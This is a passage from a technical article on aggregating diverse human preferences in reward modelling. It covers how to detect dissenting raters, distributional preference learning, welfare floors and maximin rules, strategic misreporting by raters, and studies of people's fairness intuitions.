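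$$P(\text{two raters disagree}) - P(\text{one rater's two answers disagree}) = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

Suppose 90% of a large population always picks A and 10% always picks B. Two random people disagree 18% of the time, but nobody changes their answer when asked twice, so $\tau$ is 0.36. If instead everyone prefers A and picks B by mistake 10% of the time, two people still disagree 18% of the time, but each person asked twice also gives different answers 18% of the time, so $\tau$ is zero.

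Forced choices also hide raters who have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that a 50–50 split could come from random errors, from two opposed camps, or from people who consider the responses equally good and pick one because they have to. Asking raters the same question again can't distinguish random errors from indifference, because both produce inconsistent answers, but letting raters abstain can.

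The measure has so far been tested only on synthetic data, and real raters may not make independent errors. A rater who misunderstood the instructions will probably give the same wrong answer twice and so look like a dissenter, and one who remembers their first answer will look more consistent than they are. The measure is also little use for detecting a lone dissenter, because when one rater in 1,000 dissents, $\tau$ is only 0.004. Distinguishing that from zero on a single question would take millions of labels by the paper's cautious bound.

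Testing one rater across several related questions takes far fewer answers. Suppose a steady dissenter always picks the minority's answer, while a majority rater picks it by mistake 20% of the time. A dissenter is five times as likely to give each minority answer, so $k$ in a row multiply the odds that the rater is a dissenter by $5^k$. If one rater in ten dissents, the odds start at 1 to 9, and four minority answers in a row raise them to about 69 to 1. If one in 1,000 dissents, similar odds take seven in a row. With one fewer answer, the probability that the rater is a dissenter would be just under 95% in both cases.

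Dissenters also make mistakes. If they also err 20% of the time, a reasonable test is to classify each rater by the answer they give more often. The table shows how often this test misclassifies a rater, and the rate is the same for dissenters and majority raters.

| Contested comparisons per rater | Chance of misclassifying a rater | False dissenters among 9 majority raters | False dissenters among 999 |
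| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.9 | 104 |
| 7 | 3.3% | 0.3 | 33 |
| 13 | 0.7% | 0.06 | 7 |
| 21 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 1 |

In a pool of 1,000 raters with one dissenter, a test based on seven comparisons would pick out about 33 majority raters along with the dissenter, even though seven comparisons look sufficient when we consider one rater at a time. Even after 21 comparisons, a rater the test picks out is as likely as not to be a careless member of the majority.

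Only comparisons on the contested topic can show that a rater holds a minority view on it. If one comparison in 50 concerns meat, collecting 21 of them takes about 1,050 labels from each rater. The developer also has to decide which questions belong together before looking at the answers, because a search through hundreds of topics will turn up some consistent minority patterns by chance. Comparisons alone cannot distinguish a dissenter from someone who consistently misreads the question, so the developer would also have to ask raters for their reasons.

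### Why raters disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets with several labels per comparison. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, they included the individual ratings and high-disagreement samples that Nvidia left out of its original release. After setting aside cases where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, they found that raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some raters strongly preferred one response while others strongly preferred the other on 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

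The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, allowing more than one per pair. Response length was a factor in 38% of the MultiPref disputes and 44% of the HelpSteer2 disputes. Ambiguous prompts were a factor in about a fifth of the disputes in each dataset. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or minded less, were a factor in 14% of the disputes in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

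The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotation error. That seems plausible, but they inferred the causes from the text and agreed only moderately about them. The raters weren't asked the same question twice, so the researchers couldn't check whether someone who chose the shorter response would do so again. Many of these disputes also differ from the one about meat, because a developer can let each user choose how long answers should be.

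*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an answer that looks like an error but isn't one. One person might say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, and another might say 1963, when Sabah and Sarawak joined in forming Malaysia. A rater from Sabah who prefers 1963 could look careless next to two raters who prefer 1957.

The study had 20 Malaysian participants and 107 prompts on subjects where people's backgrounds might affect their judgment. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or unacceptable and gave a reason. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Choosing a single winner on those prompts would have discarded at least one response that a majority accepted.

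This number mostly shows that people accept several answers when a form allows it. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence that rejected answers reflected real local points of view, but pairwise labels don't include these reasons.

### Reward models on contested pairs

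In theory, a reward model trained on every label should score the two responses closer together when raters are divided. Zhang and colleagues tested this with reward models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model, using 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. The score gaps were about as large on contested pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even for models trained on every label. On MultiPref pairs that most raters called a tie, a model trained on majority votes gave the response it scored higher a 66% chance of winning on average. Training on all labels lowered this to 58%, but it also lowered the figure for agreed pairs from 79% to 67%.

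A real reward model may lose information about disagreement that the idealised calculations preserve. It has few labels on any one pair, so it has to generalise from others, and it may learn that raters usually like a certain style without learning when they don't.

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, tries to keep this information by predicting a range of possible scores for each response. A simple version gives response $y$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu(y)$ and spread $s(y)$. The model then predicts

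$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(y')^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training adjusts both numbers to fit the pooled comparisons and never uses raters' identities. A response that wins and loses unpredictably tends to get a wide spread.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF by mixing its helpfulness and harmlessness labels without marking which was which. The model was more uncertain about responses on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising responses with a wide spread of predicted scores made it much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help. Zhang and colleagues found that their own distributional models were 16 percentage points more likely than standard ones to rank a random contested pair as more disputed than a random agreed one.

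These tests involved large, systematic disagreements. In HH-RLHF, the conflict came from the raters' instructions, and each instruction covered a substantial part of the data. By contrast, one dissenter among 1,000 raters would barely change a response's spread.

A wide spread also doesn't show who disagrees. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. A distributional model might correctly mark information about grants as controversial, but it wouldn't show that the people who want it are the students who can't afford college without a grant. Random errors can widen the spread too, so a wide spread doesn't even establish that people's preferences differ.

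The fitted model can even assign the wide spread to the wrong response. In the ten-rater example, each of the three pairs splits 90 to 10, so each pair's difference in means must be 1.28 times its combined spread. One solution gives A a mean of 1.28 and a spread of 1, and puts B and C close to zero with hardly any spread. Another gives B a mean of −1.28 and a spread of 1, and puts A and C close to zero with hardly any spread. Both fit the labels as closely as we like if the narrow spreads are small enough. A penalty for wide spreads would count against A, the majority's favourite, under the first solution and against B, the dissenter's favourite, under the second.

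### Choosing whom to ask

To identify dissenters, a developer needs data that show which answers came from the same person. PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences over language model responses, covers 1,500 participants from 75 countries, and Chua and colleagues cite it as evidence that these preferences vary with the person and the context. Community Alignment, which Wojtowicz and colleagues used for their welfare estimates, also records who made each choice. However, the number of comparisons each participant made on the disputed topic matters more for finding a lone dissenter than the number of participants.

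Since human labels are expensive, a developer might ask some people more questions than others. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model that guesses each person's choices from a profile. They then spend a limited budget on replacing some of the guesses with real labels. Each person $i$ has a score $U_i$, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of the labels that represent them. The method repeatedly picks the question with the largest value of approximately

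$$\text{expected reduction in error} \times w_i \times (U_i + \varepsilon)^{\rho-1}.$$

The weight $w_i$ lets the developer favour a chosen group, and a negative $\rho$ favours people whom the current labels represent badly. With the paper's settings of $\rho = -5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a person with a score of 0.6 gets 2.7 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.8, if one more label would reduce the error equally for both.

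When 20% of comparisons had real labels, policies trained this way closed 75% to 86% of the gap between training only on the model's guesses and training only on real labels, measured by how well the policies predicted people's preferences. The people in these tests were synthetic, and the "real" labels came from an existing dataset, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with live raters.

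The method could still miss a lone dissenter. A person's true answer is unknown before they are asked, so the method estimates the first model's error by comparing its prediction with the average prediction of several other models. Suppose the dissenter will pick B, but every model gives B a 5% chance. The estimated squared error is about 0.05, while the true one is 0.90. A question on which the first model predicts 50% has an estimated error of 0.25, so it gets about five times the priority, other things equal. Models are most likely to share a mistake when someone's view is unusual for their profile. Spending part of the budget on randomly chosen questions would catch some of these cases.

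## What does protection cost the other raters, and can it be exploited?

In the ten-rater example, switching from always answering A to the maximin lottery lowers the utility of each of the nine from 1 to about 0.73 and raises the dissenter's from 0 to about 0.73. The nine lose 2.45 units in total, or about 3.4 for each unit the dissenter gains. With one dissenter in a pool of 1,000, the lottery is the same, but 999 people each lose 0.27, so the total loss is about 375 units for each unit the dissenter gains.

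### Paying for part of the protection

A developer can maximise total utility subject to a welfare floor lower than the one maximin guarantees. The table shows the best policy for several floors in the ten-rater example.

| Floor | Policy | Each of the nine | The dissenter | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | always A | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | A 86%, C 14% | 0.97 | 0.1 | 8.84 |
| 0.35 | A 50%, C 50% | 0.90 | 0.35 | 8.45 |
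| 0.7 | always C | 0.80 | 0.70 | 7.90 |
| 0.727 (maximin) | C 91%, B 9% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 7.27 |

As the dissenter gains the first 0.7 units, the other nine raters lose 1.8 units in total. They lose another 0.65 as the dissenter gains the last 0.027, because the policy has to start answering B. More than a quarter of the nine raters' loss under maximin therefore brings the dissenter almost no benefit.

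Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a floor works like giving extra weight in the sum only to people who would otherwise fall below it. For floors between 0 and 0.7, the dissenter's weight rises from 1 to about 2.6. At that weight, A and C have the same weighted sum, and the floor determines how they are mixed. For floors above 0.7, the weight jumps to 24.

These researchers measure each rater's welfare relative to a coin flip. This removes the unknown constant in each rater's utilities, but assumes that everyone is equally well off with a coin flip. With this baseline, neither a welfare floor of zero nor a proportional cap on each person's loss requires a common unit across raters.

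A model that flips coins always meets a zero floor for everybody, but sometimes no other model does. If A and B are the only options, any policy that favours A puts the dissenter below zero, and any policy that favours B puts the other nine below zero. The same thing happens in a large pool if raters' preferences are so varied that every departure from coin-flipping makes somebody worse off. A guarantee that sounds modest can then rule out any useful training.

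### Floors on real preferences

For their estimates from the Community Alignment data, Wojtowicz and colleagues assumed that a person's utility is a weighted sum of 15 features of a response, and that people answer almost without error. Pooled training, the additive rule and the random-rater rule each left some of the 2,387 annotators worse off than a coin flip would have.

The random-rater rule also produced 26% less welfare than the additive rule. On that dataset, the average question split people about 80 to 20. On the Moral Machine data, where the average split was closer to 70 to 30, it produced 42% less. But when people answered almost without error, individual welfare varied least under the random-rater rule.

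The researchers then added floors at three levels. Nobody fell below the chosen floor, and average welfare dropped further as the floor approached zero. To find the source of this drop, they removed one person at a time and recalculated everyone else's welfare. With a floor that let each person lose at most 5% of their own best possible welfare, a few people accounted for almost all the effects on others. When the researchers removed one of these people, that person's floor no longer constrained the model, and everyone else's welfare rose.

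This concentration is partly built in, because a floor has no effect until somebody would fall below it. But some of the people whose protection appears to disadvantage others most may have noisy labels rather than unusual views. The method estimated 15 weights per person from an average of 57 comparisons, and from as few as 20 for some people. When the researchers randomly split each person's answers in half and used each half to estimate people's effects on one another (without floors), the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39.

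The linear model correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. Adding squared terms raised this to 77.3%, but made the predicted probabilities less accurate. If the model with squared terms were correct, a developer who used the linear one would lose 4% of total welfare. The two models' estimates of individual welfare correlated at 0.79, so the averages are more reliable than any claim about a particular person.

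### Lying about the compromise

So far every rater has reported honestly. Suppose the dissenter reports that C is worth 0.5 to them instead of 0.7. The dissenter now appears worse off under C, so maximin raises the share of B answers from 9% to 23%. The dissenter's true utility rises from 0.73 to 0.77, and the utility of each of the other nine raters falls to 0.62.

The dissenter gains more from a bigger lie, up to a point. If they report a value for C just above 0.2, they get 0.81. Below 0.2, maximin drops C as a compromise and splits evenly between A and B, so the dissenter gets only 0.5. To find the best lie, the dissenter therefore needs to know how the others value C. When labels are comparisons, a rater can't enter a number, but they can pick B over C more consistently than they honestly would.

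A single majority rater can do this too. If one of the nine reports C as 0.6 instead of 0.8, that person appears to be the worst-off rater and maximin shifts toward A. All nine rise to 0.82 and the dissenter falls to 0.64. If both sides report that C has no value, the policy never gives the compromise and everyone ends up with 0.5.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that raters can game MaxMin-RLHF in a similar way. Suppose one rater cares only about accuracy and another cares equally about accuracy and warmth. The first response scores 0.5 on both, and the second scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters report honestly, maximin picks the first response, which is worth 0.5 to each. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth, the first response appears worthless to that rater, so maximin picks the second.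 The first rater then gets 0.75 and the other gets 0.375.

A rater can also exploit the additive rule by lying. In another of their examples, most raters care mildly about one feature, and a lone rater claims to care intensely about a feature that actually matters to nobody. The claim outweighs everyone else's mild preferences, so the rule picks a response that is nearly worthless to them but very slightly better for the liar. This works only because the method lets raters report preferences of very different strength. If everyone's scale must run from 0 to 1, as in the ten-rater example, the additive rule chooses A whatever the dissenter reports.

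Under pooled training, raters can gain from a milder kind of exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a model answers with the fitted probabilities, a rater gains by labelling more consistently than their true preferences warrant. With a strongly optimised policy, the dissenter has too little influence to change the result by lying. Whatever they do, A wins at least 90% of its comparisons and C wins at most 55%.

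### Why no rule has everything

A rule is strategy-proof if no rater can gain by misreporting. It is efficient if no other lottery over responses would make some rater better off and none worse off. In *Collective Choice under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2003) proved that when raters either like or dislike each response, no rule that treats raters and responses symmetrically can be efficient and strategy-proof while guaranteeing every rater an individual fair share. The result also applies to graded utilities, because a rule for graded utilities must also handle raters who value every response at 0 or 1.

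They conjectured that it would be impossible to guarantee even the weaker property that everyone has some positive probability of getting a response they like. Brandl and co-authors proved this in 2021. Brandt writes in *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences* that the proof covers cases with at least four responses and six raters. The conditional utilitarian rule has all three properties when there are only three responses, but a language model has far more than three possible responses.

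Since no rule is perfect, it helps to know how much a rater can gain by lying. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, Aziz, Lederer and Vollen (2026) measure this as the largest factor by which a rater can multiply their own utility by lying.

| Rule | Efficient | Individual fair share | Largest gain from lying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval voting | yes | no | none |
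| Conditional utilitarian | no | yes | none |
| Egalitarian (leximin) | yes | yes | grows with the number of responses |
| Nash product | yes | yes | a factor of 2 |

Their example for the egalitarian rule has seven raters. Two accept only response X, three accept X or Y, one accepts Y or Z, and one accepts only Z. The rule picks X and Z half the time each. If the rater who accepts Y or Z claims to accept only Y, the rule must pick each response a third of the time to do as well as possible by the worst-off rater. The liar then gets an acceptable response two-thirds of the time, up from half. The lie works because the rule still has to pick Z sometimes for the rater who accepts nothing else, and the liar benefits whenever it does.

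In *Fair mixing*, Aziz and colleagues prove that such lies no longer benefit the liar if the system can withhold from people the outcomes they claim to dislike. In the seven-rater example, the liar would get only Y, and would get it a third of the time. A club can withhold outcomes this way by turning away members who said they couldn't attend, but a chatbot with one policy for all users can't withhold an answer from just one of them.

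The Nash product rule does better in the ten-rater example because the dissenter can't gain by lying. Whatever the dissenter reports, the rule guarantees each of the other nine raters at least 0.9. As long as the nine get that much, the dissenter can get at most 0.35, which is also the result of reporting honestly.

But one of the nine can still gain by claiming that C is worthless. The policy's share of C falls from 50% to about 32%, which raises the liar from 0.90 to 0.94 and cuts the dissenter from 0.35 to 0.22. The factor of 2 limits how much a liar gains, but not how much others lose. In simulations by Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash product rule in almost every case, though never by much.

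### Averages, medians and strategic majorities

When preference vectors are averaged, an honest minority wins slightly less than its proportional share of disputes. Feffer and colleagues show that the minority does much worse once both groups report strategically. Whatever vector the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that makes the average point exactly in the majority's preferred direction. So if the two groups reach an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

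A 10% minority whose vector is at right angles to the majority's wins 7% of disputes when everyone reports honestly. The majority can reduce this to zero by tilting its report about 6° away from the minority. A tilt of 0.06° is enough against one dissenter in 1,000. With a 10% minority, no equilibrium exists if the groups' vectors are more than about 174° apart, which means the groups disagree about almost everything.

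Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the members of each group needn't coordinate, provided they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Voters might learn this from polls, but paid raters rarely see others' votes or the fitted model. The result is more worrying for public consultations on how an AI system should behave than for ordinary labelling work.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using medians instead. Their method estimates each rater's weights, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the least favourable weights still consistent with the data. A rater who wants more of a feature than the median rater gains nothing by claiming to want far more, because the median stays the same. The method is only approximately strategy-proof because it must estimate the weights from noisy labels, but the possible gain from lying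 shrinks as each rater supplies more labels.

This guarantee requires that policies can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Without some such assumption, the researchers prove that any strategy-proof method with $k$ raters can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best possible total welfare. Suppose ten raters have ten different favourites, each worthless to everyone else, but share a second choice that they all value almost as highly. Choosing that shared option gives a total of nearly 10. A strategy-proof method can do little better than follow one rater or choose from a pair of options fixed in advance, so its total is about 1.

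Even when raters report honestly, the median sides with the majority in every dispute, so this method overrules the dissenter too. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim that with enough raters and labels their method approaches the policy with the highest total welfare. They assume the median converges to the mean, which is reasonable when opinions spread evenly around the average. The assumption fails when a small group cares intensely, because the method resists exaggeration by ignoring intensity, even when it is sincere. If 90% of raters mildly want more of a feature, with weight 0.1, and 10% strongly want less, with weight −1, the mean is slightly negative but the median stays at 0.1 however many raters join.

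### Careless and malicious raters

A rater can distort maximin without trying to. Suppose ten raters agree completely, but one has mislabelled so many comparisons that that rater's fitted utilities look like the dissenter's. Maximin then lowers the utility of all ten from 1 to about 0.73.

This becomes almost certain as the pool grows. If raters err 20% of the time and each labels seven comparisons on a topic, the chance that at least one looks like a dissenter is 29% in a pool of ten and 97% in a pool of a hundred. A rule that protects the worst-off individual in a large pool will therefore often protect the rater who made the most errors.

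A malicious rater can do more damage. Suppose everyone else wants A, and one person claims to value only an abusive reply. The additive rule never gives that reply. The random-rater and Nash product rules give it with probability $1/n$, or 0.1% in a pool of 1,000. Maximin gives it half the time, however large the pool. A sincere dissenter with only one acceptable answer would produce the same probabilities, so the two cases can't be distinguished from the preferences alone.

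A developer could remove abusive replies from the options before applying any rule, but would then be deciding which minority views count. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a constraint that limits how far any one person's preferences may lower everyone else's average welfare, without judging the views themselves. Combined with maximin and a maximum loss of 0.05 compared with always answering A, it would keep the abusive reply to 5% of answers. The sincere dissenter in the ten-rater example could still get C a quarter of the time, for an expected utility of 0.175, because C lowers the others' welfare much less than B does. People who can accept a compromise do better under this constraint, whatever their motives.

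### Which rule do people prefer?

Whether the nine would willingly accept a worse outcome to protect the dissenter is partly an empirical question. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies, with 2,508 participants in total, that tested a version of this question. In their main task, members of a group harvested trees from fields of unequal density. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's total harvest, mostly by helping in the dense fields, or help the worst-off members. Some chose without knowing which field would be theirs.

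Participants behind this veil of ignorance chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew their position. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning how it affected them. Attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the difference, and participants behind the veil mentioned fairness more often. This counts somewhat against Harsanyi's prediction that people behind such a veil would maximise the average. But everyone in this task could see who was worst off, and preference labels don't show that.

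In *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024), Moore, Choi and Levine showed people groups whose members valued the options differently and asked which option was the best compromise. When the additive rule and the Nash product selected different options, participants strongly preferred the Nash product's choice. For the ten raters and a single response, the Nash product selects C, because A and B each leave somebody with nothing. However, the participants weren't members of the groups they judged, so they had nothing to lose by being generous.

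In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues had participants in small groups write opinions on political and moral questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted statements meant to win the whole group's agreement, and a reward model ranked the drafts using its predictions of each member's reaction. More than 65% of the time, participants preferred the resulting statements to the best opinions written by people.

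In one test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when generating the statement. The excluded members were more likely to disagree with it than those whose opinions the model had seen, so including someone's opinion made a difference they noticed. But each person in these groups was a substantial fraction of the whole and had explained their view in writing, unlike a lone dissenter among 1,000 raters.
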